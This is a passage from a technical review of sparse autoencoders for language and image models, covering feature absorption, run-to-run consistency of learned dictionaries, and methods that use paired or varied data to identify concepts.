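The true codes for real activations are unknown, so O'Neill and colleagues measured interpretability instead. They trained three methods with 16,896 atoms each on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4o wrote explanations for 500 features per method, and a second copy used the explanations to predict which examples would activate each feature. The researchers scored these predictions by F1, where 1 is perfect.

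| Encoder | Reconstruction error (normalised) | Average active features | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

The MLP's score is good evidence against the worry that stronger encoders produce features nobody can understand. It is weaker evidence that they recover features better, because sparse coding was the best method on synthetic data but showed no gain here. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained sparse coding poorly.

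Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the codes to perform eight text-labelling tasks. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, the classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy with codes from classical dictionary learning, 94.6% with codes from a TopK SAE and 95.6% with the raw activations. Dictionary learning's advantage over raw activations is too small to be of much practical use.

### How sparse must the latent variables be?

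In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for an exact formula for the best SAE. Their SAE uses one weight matrix for both encoding and decoding and has no bias or sparsity penalty. They state that if the true atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons, using those atoms as the weights minimises the reconstruction error. They also show that even this SAE can return the wrong codes.

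In their example of "feature shrinking", two atoms point in opposite directions with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, and the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. In their example of "feature vanishing", the three atoms at 120 degrees have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

Much of this error is unavoidable because the activation does not determine the original strengths. The opposite atoms largely cancel, so the activation contains only the difference of 0.2 between their strengths. The three atoms at 120 degrees add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged, and (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) produces the same point as (0.4, 0.2, 0). The encoder adds only the further error from (0.4, 0.2, 0) to (0.3, 0, 0).

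The formula also fails for some polygons. With four hidden units, an SAE can use the weights (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) to reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, whatever the true atoms are. The three atoms at 120 degrees give a worse reconstruction whenever two latent variables are active at once. If the first two both have strength 1, each gets a score of 0.5, and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be.

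The positive result is easier to defend. If the latent variables are so sparse that two are almost never active at once, and no two atoms have a positive dot product, then the score for the active atom is exactly right. All the other scores are zero or negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. Cui and colleagues prove that the true atoms are an optimal solution in this limit.

Real SAEs are far from this limit, since they often have dozens of active features. The condition on dot products is also restrictive, because at most $2d$ nonzero vectors in $d$ dimensions can satisfy it. For GPT-2 small, that allows 1,536 atoms, a tenth of the number O'Neill and colleagues used. The first version of the paper presented its results as conditions for identifiable SAEs, but the version published at ICLR 2026 more aptly presents them as limits.

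Cui and colleagues also propose a remedy. If $r$ is the error in the code, an SAE with the true dictionary has a loss of $\|Dr\|^2$, whereas recovery requires a small $\|r\|^2$. They try to bring the two closer by weighting each coordinate of the activation:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i\gamma_i^2(x_i-\hat x_i)^2 .$$

The method gives smaller weights to coordinates that mix many latent variables. Nobody can observe the mixing directly, so it uses variance as a guide, assuming that high variance indicates less mixing.

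In simulations, the weighted SAE recovered the latent variables more accurately than the unweighted SAE when those variables were not very sparse. On Pythia-160M, it raised an automatic interpretability score in all 12 layers, by an average of 3.8 percentage points (range 0.8 to 6.9). The original scores ranged from 71.6% to 79.5%. The weights cannot restore information that the activation lacks, because an error $r$ with $Dr=0$ does not affect the loss, whatever the weights are.

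### The right dictionary with the wrong codes

Two different codes can be equally sparse and produce the same activation. Suppose a dictionary has one atom each for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", and the two gender differences are equal, so that queen − king = woman − man. Then queen + man = king + woman. An SAE could learn all four atoms correctly and reconstruct the activation perfectly while activating the wrong pair. This dictionary violates the spark condition for two active atoms. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar construction to show that two encoders can use the same dictionary and satisfy the same bound on reconstruction error but return different codes.

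*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero presented at an ICLR workshop in April 2026, gives upper and lower bounds on the error in the codes. The upper bound depends on how similar the atoms are and how many are active. The lower bound comes from instability when the SAE repeatedly decodes and encodes a code. The proposed fix, a loss term that rewards self-consistent codes, improved recovery on synthetic data and works with existing SAE designs.

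### When a wrong dictionary has the lower loss

A better encoder or optimiser does not help if the loss is lower for the wrong features. Suppose a token can have two properties, "starts with S" and "is the word *short*", with perpendicular unit-length atoms $a_1$ and $a_2$. Of all tokens, 20% have only the first property, 5% have both and 75% have neither, so the second never occurs alone.

With two features, the true solution uses $a_1$ and $a_2$. The alternative, as in the labrador example, replaces $a_2$ with $(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt2$ and turns the first feature off whenever the second is active. A ReLU encoder can do this with the weights $a_1-a_2$ and $\sqrt2\,a_2$. With only one feature, the autoencoder can use either $a_1$ or a mixture of the two directions. The mixture with the lowest reconstruction error is about $0.97a_1+0.23a_2$.

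| Solution | Average reconstruction error | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, true atoms | 0 | 0.300 |
| Two features, one absorbed | 0 | 0.271 |
| One feature, true atom | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| One feature, mixed atom | 0.038 | 0.255 |

The absorbed solution has a lower loss than the true one for any positive sparsity penalty. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) proved this for atoms of unrestricted length, and the table shows that it also holds for atoms of length one. The mixed atom has the lower loss unless the penalty is very large. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a one-feature SAE with the same probabilities. The SAE mixed in the second direction at about a quarter of the strength of the first, close to the ratio of 0.24 calculated here.

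Absorption also occurs in language models. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had a feature for words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its atom contained a small part of the "starts with S" direction. Removing that part eliminated most of the feature's effect on the model's answer about the first letter, so the first-letter information had moved to the "short" feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Someone who used a feature affected by absorption to detect deception, for example, could miss arbitrary cases.

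Changing an SAE's width cannot fix both absorption and mixing, because wider SAEs have more absorption and narrower ones mix more directions into each feature. In tests with 128 to 65,536 features, mixing fell sharply as width increased but never reached zero. Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct the data from each of several nested subsets of their features. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they recovered a simple hierarchy that an ordinary SAE absorbed. But their smallest subsets are in effect narrow SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues found more mixing in them. Jin, Wang and colleagues proposed another remedy in *C²R* (2026), which penalises inconsistent use of features across samples.

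Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give a rule for when mixing concepts lowers the error. In a model with three concepts and two atoms, adding concept $i$ to the atom for $j$ helps if $j$ occurs with $i$ more often than without it. They conclude that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, not on their correlation. However, their model has no bias. By their rule, a concept present in 90% of texts would mix with any independent concept, but a bias could represent most of it instead. In the experiments on feature hedging, independent concepts did not mix, because the bias accounted for the concept without a feature. Correlation probably matters more in ordinary SAEs than this model suggests.

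### Concepts that extend across an image

An SAE's loss also treats every activation separately. In an image model, each activation corresponds to one patch of the image, so shuffling the patches would not change the loss. This amounts to assuming that neighbouring patches have independent codes, although an object usually covers several of them. In October 2026, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues) linked this assumption to a common fault, in which several features each cover scattered pieces of one object.

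Their alternative splits each code into two parts. The first part comes only from the neighbouring patches and is trained to vary smoothly. The second part accounts for the rest, such as edges and small objects. On activations of the image model DINOv2, the F1 score of the best TopK features for labelled object classes rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a supervised probe's score.

The researchers also compared matched pairs of SAEs on synthetic images in 300 settings. With TopK, the new method recovered the true concepts more accurately in every setting. The synthetic concepts were designed to be partly smooth and partly local, which favours the method. Removing only the smoothness terms made recovery worse, so the split into two parts does not explain the whole improvement. The new method had a higher reconstruction error than the ordinary TopK SAE in all 300 settings, so choosing by reconstruction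 error would always have selected the less accurate dictionary.

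## Do separately trained sparse autoencoders learn the same features?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's dictionary against. Researchers can instead train the SAE again from a different random seed and compare the two dictionaries, which tests run-to-run identifiability. Two papers from 2025 report this comparison and reach conclusions that seem to conflict, especially about TopK SAEs.

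### Pairing up the features

The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing their features first. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the atoms and once on the encoder's weight vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7, and called the other features orphans.

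Their main test used TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Two SAEs that saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Comparing an SAE with more runs matched more of its features, but the gains were slow. With nine seeds, about 35% of a Pythia SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

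The orphans were harder to interpret on average, but many made sense. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal text, and its automatic explanation scored 0.91 out of 1 for predicting which passages would activate it. The algorithm had paired it with a feature that responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A single training run therefore misses features that a researcher would find interesting.

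Overlap fell when the SAE had more features or more of them active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty on total activation overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between SAEs to the loss function's many local optima. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a definitive list of the features a model uses.

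### An average borrowed from ICA

Song and colleagues replied that high consistency is attainable. They measured it with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a standard score in ICA research. For two dictionaries with atoms $d_1,\dots,d_n$ and $d'_1,\dots,d'_n$,

$$\mathrm{MCC}(D,D')=\frac1n\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|d_i^\top d'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_{\pi(i)}\|},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical except for the order, length and sign of their atoms.

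The argument that TopK training leads to a unique dictionary assumes an encoder that recovers every $k$-sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues proved that no overcomplete TopK SAE with $k\ge2$ has such an encoder, so evidence that TopK training leads to a unique dictionary has to come from experiments.

In a small simulation by Song and colleagues, the TopK SAE scored 0.97 and the ordinary ReLU SAE scored 0.63, but low dimensions inflate these scores. By a rough calculation, two random dictionaries of 16 atoms in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the ReLU SAE did hardly better than chance. Agreement between runs rose during training along with agreement with the true features, which is why Song and colleagues use agreement between runs as a proxy for recovery of the true features.

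The SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, with 16,384 features for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Gemma-2-2B. Random dictionaries in Pythia's 768 dimensions would score only about 0.14.

| Type of SAE | MCC between runs, Pythia-160M | MCC between runs, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

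Common features were the most consistent. In the TopK SAE for Pythia, matched features that activated on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.51. The average was 0.84 for those active on 54 to 1,200 tokens per million, and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. This is a drawback for using SAEs to find rare but dangerous behaviour. Matched features with higher cosines also had more similar meanings. GPT-4.1 rated the similarity of their explanations on a ten-point scale, and pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

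### One pair of dictionaries, two statistics

A toy example shows how far the choice of statistic can matter. Suppose two SAEs have three atoms each, with these cosines:

| | $d'_1$ | $d'_2$ | $d'_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| $d_2$ | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| $d_3$ | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

We match $d_1$ with $d'_2$. Both $d_2$ and $d_3$ are closest to $d'_1$, but only one of them can be matched with it. Matching $d_3$ with $d'_1$ and $d_2$ with $d'_3$ gives the highest possible total, 0.98 + 0.66 + 0.69 = 2.33, so the MCC is 2.33/3 = 0.78. Only one of the three pairs reaches 0.7, so the shared fraction is 33%. These SAEs would seem consistent to a reader who saw only the MCC, but unreliable to one who saw only the shared fraction. Matched cosines of 1, 1 and 0.33 would give the same MCC but a shared fraction of 67%.

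The statistic explains only part of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose report an average similarity of 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 for the rest. Since at least 42% of features were in the first group, the average for the whole dictionary is between 0.49 and 0.72, below the 0.82 that Song and colleagues found on the same language model. The published counts of matched pairs also imply that more than half of the pairs included in the 0.82 average had a cosine above 0.7.

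So the SAEs themselves must have differed in consistency. On Pythia, Song and colleagues used half as many features as Paulo and Belrose, and their best TopK SAE had only 20 active at a time. Paulo and Belrose's experiments found that both choices raise overlap. The difference in training length should have had the opposite effect, since Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens, yet they found less agreement. The two teams also studied different layers.

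### Is TopK more or less stable than ReLU?

The rankings of architectures directly contradict each other, whichever statistic is used. Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each architecture and kept the one with the highest agreement, so they did not compare architectures at equal sparsity. The best TopK setting was the sparsest they tried, and the best ReLU setting on Pythia had the strongest penalty, so wider searches might have changed both scores. Their ReLU SAE also had many dead features, which almost never activate. These features receive little or no training signal, so their atoms stay close to their random starting points and have no real match in another run.

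A much larger experiment supports Paulo and Belrose on this point. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 features on a middle layer of GPT-2, using 96 seeds for the main TopK design. For each feature, they estimated the probability that another run contains a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. They call a feature stable if this probability is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

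| Type of SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |

The ReLU design was the most stable and had the worst reconstruction. TopK became less stable as more features were active, which fits the high score at $k=20$. More training reduced the share of unstable features in the main TopK design, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

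Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable features. Switching off unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-token predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower frequency.

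Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that an SAE often finds the right region of activation space but divides it differently in each training run. In a 32-dimensional simulation, they placed 20 of 100 true atoms in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many pairs of directions can produce the same point in a plane, so different pairs can fit the data about equally well.

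In GPT-2, the main directions of one run's unstable atoms also described the unstable atoms of other runs well. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because the unstable atoms had an effective dimension of about 460, or roughly 60% of the whole space, and two subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal anyway.

### Tying atoms to the data

One remedy is to restrict where atoms can go. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build each atom from averages of real activations. They first summarise the data by 32,000 cluster centres $c_j$, and then define

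$$d_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j+\lambda_i,\qquad w_{ij}\ge0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1,$$

where training adjusts the weights $w_{ij}$ and a small correction $\lambda_i$. Without the correction, every atom lies in the convex hull of the centres, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

On the image model DINOv2, the average cosine between matched atoms was 0.93 for archetypal autoencoders, up from 0.54 for TopK, while the variance explained barely changed (89.3%, compared with 89.5% for TopK). Fel and colleagues also used images containing four objects from a known set, and looked for one feature per object that signalled its presence. Classifying objects as present or absent using these features was about 94% accurate for archetypal autoencoders and 81% for TopK. With a set of 20 objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the improvement is larger than it looks.

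Some of the stability may come from the initialization. In the published pseudocode, atom $i$ starts at centre $i$ with no randomness, so two runs that use the same centres start with the same dictionary. The largest cosine similarity between two atoms in a dictionary was also 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK. Such near-duplicates make it hard to determine which of the two atoms should be active. All these experiments used image models, so they don't show whether the method works on text.

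As a different remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed duplicates, built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but the method requires training several SAEs first. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead adds a penalty on the SAE's weights, and adopts the 0.7 criterion for shared features.

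### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still explain the same text differently, because their encoders can activate different features, as in the earlier example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello therefore compare the codes of two SAEs as well as their atoms. After matching the atoms, they divide the number of features active in both codes by the number active in either.

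Two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 40 active features each, had atoms with an average cosine of 0.81, but they shared only about 23 of their 40 active features on a typical token. This is an overlap of 0.40, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number active in either SAE. Explaining a model's answer by listing its active features would therefore produce a substantially different list with each SAE.

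Restricted isometry would rule out such ambiguity, but nobody can check it for every possible combination of atoms. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello require it only for combinations that occur. Take the codes of two random inputs, and let $S$ be the set of atoms active in either. Their approximate condition applies the restricted isometry inequality only to lists of weights on $S$. For atoms of length one, they measure violations by

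$$R(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\neq j\in S}(d_i^\top d_j)^2 ,$$

which they write in an equivalent form. It is zero if the atoms are orthogonal and 0.25 for two atoms with a cosine of 0.5. In training, they approximate $S$ by the $2k$ atoms with the largest scores for one input and add this quantity to the loss.

Their theorem states that if two SAEs satisfy the condition and reconstruct the data well, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, up to order and sign. The remaining differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero. While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, they found that one assumption about the variety of the codes was too weak and replaced it. The theorem also assumes that for every atom, there are two inputs that share only that atom. This is harder to accept for language, because hierarchies such as "dog" and "labrador" violate this assumption too.

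The identifiable SAE (iSAE) modifies TopK by keeping the $k$ scores largest in absolute value, so activations can be negative, and by adding the penalty $R(S)$. A second version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the single encoding step with five. On simulated data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the average cosine between runs rose from 0.61 for TopK to 0.999 for iSAE-ME, and the overlap of active features rose from 0.11 to 0.997. The simulation favours the new design because half of the true weights were negative, and a TopK SAE would need two opposite atoms for each true atom.

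The results on Pythia-160M were less impressive:

| Type of SAE | Reconstruction error | Cosine between atoms | Overlap of active features | Relative difference between codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| TopK with negative activations | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

On one model, allowing negative activations produced the whole gain in consistency, and adding the penalty reduced it. But on DINOv2, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction on both models, but lower overlap and less similar atoms than plain TopK. The researchers suspect that optimisation is now the main obstacle.

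On DINOv2, ordinary TopK SAEs with 40 active features reached an average cosine of 0.84. When Fel and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with archetypal ones, they reported only 0.54 for TopK SAEs with about 200 active features out of 2,000. Much of the instability that archetypal SAEs remove may therefore come from the choice of sparsity.

### How much data does agreement need?

In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used the strict criterion of Paulo and Belrose on Gemma-2-2B:

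| Training tokens | Features shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Features shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so stopping training when the error levelled off would have meant stopping long before the features stabilized. ReLU again gave more reproducible features.

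These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because each comes from comparing a small run with a large one, and Ghosh and colleagues did not compare two runs of 500 million tokens. The runs may also have shared their starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs the paper describes, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the initial weights were independent. Shared starting weights would make the features look more reproducible than they are. Paulo and Belrose raised the same concern about a study that matched features across layers of Gemma 2, because its SAEs had all started from the same random seed.

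### Why agreement is not enough

If two SAEs have both recovered the true dictionary, their learned dictionaries must be similar. Suppose each run learns an atom that has a cosine of 0.97 with the same true atom. Each learned atom is then about 14 degrees from the true one, so the two learned atoms are at most about 28 degrees apart and have a cosine of at least 0.88. If two dictionaries differ by much more than this, at least one of them is wrong.

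However, the average similarity between runs can be low even when each SAE recovers the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on data generated from 80 true atoms. The best matches to the true atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but the MCC between runs was only 0.77. The spare atoms gave each SAE several ways to represent the same true atom, and different runs learned different ones.

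Comparing separately trained SAEs can also expose features that only look meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatic explanations of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

But agreement between runs cannot reveal an error that every run learns. In the earlier example of feature absorption, a faulty pair of features had a lower loss than the true pair. Every well-trained run would learn the same faulty pair, and the MCC between the runs would be 1.

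## Can paired or varied data identify the concepts that activations alone cannot?

Different data might expose an error shared by every SAE trained on the same activations. Nonlinear ICA became solvable once researchers recorded the condition that produced each data point, and causal representation learning still relies on contrasts between conditions. Work from 2024 and 2025 applied this idea to language models, using contrasts between datasets, between paired texts and between successive tokens.

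### Datasets that each favour a concept

Rajendran and colleagues assume the data are $x=h(z)$, where $z$ is a latent vector and $h$ is an unknown, smooth, invertible function. They define a concept as a linear map on the latent space. The value of an atomic concept is a single number, $a^\top z$, such as how red an object is. The concept "small dark red objects" combines two atomic concepts, redness and size.

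Now suppose someone filters a large collection of images, keeping those whose redness seems to be about $b$. These judgements are noisy, and if the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the remaining images follow the concept-conditional distribution

$$p_b(z)\propto p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a^\top z-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the whole collection and can have any shape. Comparing two such datasets, with target values $b_1$ and $b_2$, cancels both $p$ and the effect of $h$ on the densities:

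$$\log\frac{p_{b_1}(x)}{p_{b_2}(x)}=\frac{b_1-b_2}{\sigma^2}\,a^\top z+\text{constant}.$$

The best possible classifier for telling the two datasets apart therefore computes redness, up to scale and shift, however nonlinear $h$ is.

The theorem extends this to $n$ linearly independent atomic concepts. The unfiltered collection and $n+1$ filtered datasets are typically enough to recover every concept's value, up to order, scale and shift. For any two of the concepts, some dataset must be filtered for the first but not the second. Researchers don't need to know in advance which concepts define each dataset. Learning five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional latent space takes about seven datasets, whereas recovering the whole space would take about 1,000. With only the seven, everything outside the span of the five concepts remains undetermined.

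The formula depends on the noise being Gaussian. If the noise were Laplace, the log ratio would be constant outside the range between $b_1$ and $b_2$. Nobody knows how this noise is distributed in real collections of text.

In simulations with two to four concepts and up to eight latent dimensions, a linear map from the learned representation explained 94–99% of the variance in the true concept values. The MCC, which here matches single learned coordinates with single concepts, ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. In one setting the two scores were 99% and 0.86, so some mixing between concepts remained despite the nearly perfect linear fit.

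### From steering vectors to steering matrices

For language models, Rajendran and colleagues assume that the network already represents truthfulness linearly. They build on Inference-Time Intervention, a method by Li and colleagues that averages the activation differences between true and false answers and adds the result to the model's activations as it generates text. They argue that averaging works because every pair differs in truthfulness by the same amount, while the other differences cancel. This holds only if nothing else changes systematically between true and false answers.

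Their own version gives more weight to pairs that resemble the current prompt. If $\Delta_i$ is the activation difference for pair $i$, and $e(x)$ and $e_i$ are sentence embeddings of the prompt and of the pair's false answer, the steering vector is

$$\eta(x)=\sum_i \big(e_i^\top e(x)\big)\,\Delta_i=\Big(\sum_i\Delta_i e_i^\top\Big)e(x).$$

The bracketed expression is a fixed "steering matrix". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the multiple-choice accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the plain average. It also changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.41, compared with 0.27 for the plain average. The experiment used labelled pairs for a single concept, so it does not test the theorem about $n+2$ datasets.

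### Modelling what changes between two texts

Under superposition, no linear map can recover every concept's value from one embedding. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by modelling differences between paired texts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts but share their shape and object.

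Assume that embeddings are linear in the concept values $c$, so that $f(x)=Ac$. For a pair of texts $x$ and $\tilde x$,

$$f(\tilde x)-f(x)=A(\tilde c-c)=A_V\,\delta_V .$$

Here $V$ is the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs, $\delta_V$ lists their changes, and the columns of $A_V$ are their directions. All other concepts cancel. The directions in $A_V$ can be linearly independent if $V$ has no more concepts than the embedding has dimensions.

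A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) encodes these differences with one linear layer and reconstructs them with another. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of nonzero entries in the code. In practice, the limit is placed on the sum of the entries' absolute values instead, which is easier to optimise.

### Why a linear map is not enough for steering

Without the limit on nonzero entries, perfect reconstruction determines the decoder only up to an invertible matrix $L$, so its weights are $Q=A_VL$. Let $a_j$ be the direction of concept $j$, and let $e_k$ be the list with a 1 in position $k$ and 0 elsewhere. The decoder's $k$-th column is

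$$Qe_k=A_VLe_k=\sum_j L_{jk}\,a_j ,$$

and adding it to an embedding gives

$$f(x)+Qe_k=A\Big(c+\sum_j L_{jk}\,e_j\Big).$$

The single step changes every concept for which $L_{jk}$ is not zero. Suppose $a_1$ changes the language from English to French and $a_2$ changes the gender from male to female. A decoder with the columns $a_1+a_2$ and $a_1-a_2$ reconstructs all shifts perfectly, but adding its first column to a context that calls for "king" pushes the model towards "reine" rather than "roi" or "queen". Separating the two concepts requires pairs in which only one concept changes, and the method was meant to work without such pairs.

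A sparsity limit can rule out the mixed columns. If half the pairs change only the language and half only the gender, the correct columns need one nonzero entry per pair, while the mixed columns always need two. Joshi and colleagues use an argument by Lachapelle and colleagues to prove more generally that when the limit equals the true average number of changing concepts, every optimal decoder has the correct columns up to order and scale. Adding column $k$ then changes only a single concept $j$, giving $A(c+\lambda e_j)$.

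### Concepts that change together

The theorem requires pairs varied enough that, for each concept $k$, every other concept changes in at least one pair that leaves $k$ fixed. A single pair may change most of the concepts, but no two concepts may always change together. If language and gender always changed together, representing their change would take two nonzero entries with the correct columns and also with almost any mixture of them, so sparsity could not identify the correct columns.

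The problem is milder if the language sometimes changes alone but the gender changes only when the language does. The pairs then determine the language direction $a_1$ but, as with "dog" and "labrador", leave the gender direction ambiguous. For any number $\beta$, the direction $a_2-\beta a_1$ fits the pairs just as sparsely as the true gender direction $a_2$.

The theorem also requires the sizes of the changes to vary continuously, which excludes binary concepts. With two binary concepts, every shift lies along $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_1+a_2$ or $a_1-a_2$. The sparsest pair of columns consists of the two most common of these directions, whether or not they are $a_1$ and $a_2$. If each concept is present in half the texts, the texts are paired at random and the correlation between the concepts exceeds one third, then $a_1+a_2$ is more common than either concept's own direction, so the sparsest solution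 is wrong.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that any two prompts can form a pair. But two random texts may differ in almost anything, so $V$ would include nearly every concept in the corpus and could easily exceed the number of dimensions. The guarantee is more plausible for pairs that differ in only a few concepts.

### How well shift autoencoders work

The main experiments used last-layer embeddings from Gemma-2-2B. Gemma Scope is a published collection of SAEs trained on a large corpus without pairs. The table gives the MCC between features and known concept labels:

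| Data | SSAE | Gemma Scope | TopK SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Two concepts, up to two changes per pair | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one change per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
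| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The SSAE had its largest advantage in the third row, where the concepts are correlated but each pair changes only one of them, which suits the method especially well. On the last four datasets, which contain more realistic text, it beat Gemma Scope by only 0.01 to 0.08, and probes trained on labels did better than both.

The SSAE's English-to-French direction, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, where ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. In text about stereotypically male professions, steering with the SSAE's gender direction produced female pronouns at a lower strength than steering with Gemma Scope's.

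The theorem assumes that the SSAE has exactly as many features as there are changing concepts. Since nobody knows this number for real text, the experiments used as many features as the embedding has dimensions. Separate tests with more features than concepts gave a much lower MCC but better steering, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that better identification improves steering.

### Using the order of the tokens

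Ordinary text also contains a contrast, because each token follows others. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, model the activation $x_t$ at token $t$ as

$$x_t=Az_t,\qquad z_t=Mz_t+\sum_{\tau}B_\tau z_{t-\tau}+\epsilon_t .$$

The matrix $M$ describes how concepts influence one another within a token, $B_\tau$ describes influence from $\tau$ tokens earlier, and $\epsilon_t$ is independent noise.

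Earlier methods for such data allow nonlinear relations, but they cannot handle language models because they need a Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, at every training step. IDOL ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and iCITRIS could not go beyond 16. With several thousand dimensions, a single Jacobian would take about ten seconds on a modern processor even if it fitted in memory. Training needs millions of them, and one million would take 116 days. In the linear model, the derivatives come directly from $M$ and $B_\tau$. On simulated data with up to 1,024 dimensions, the linear method kept an MCC of about 0.9.

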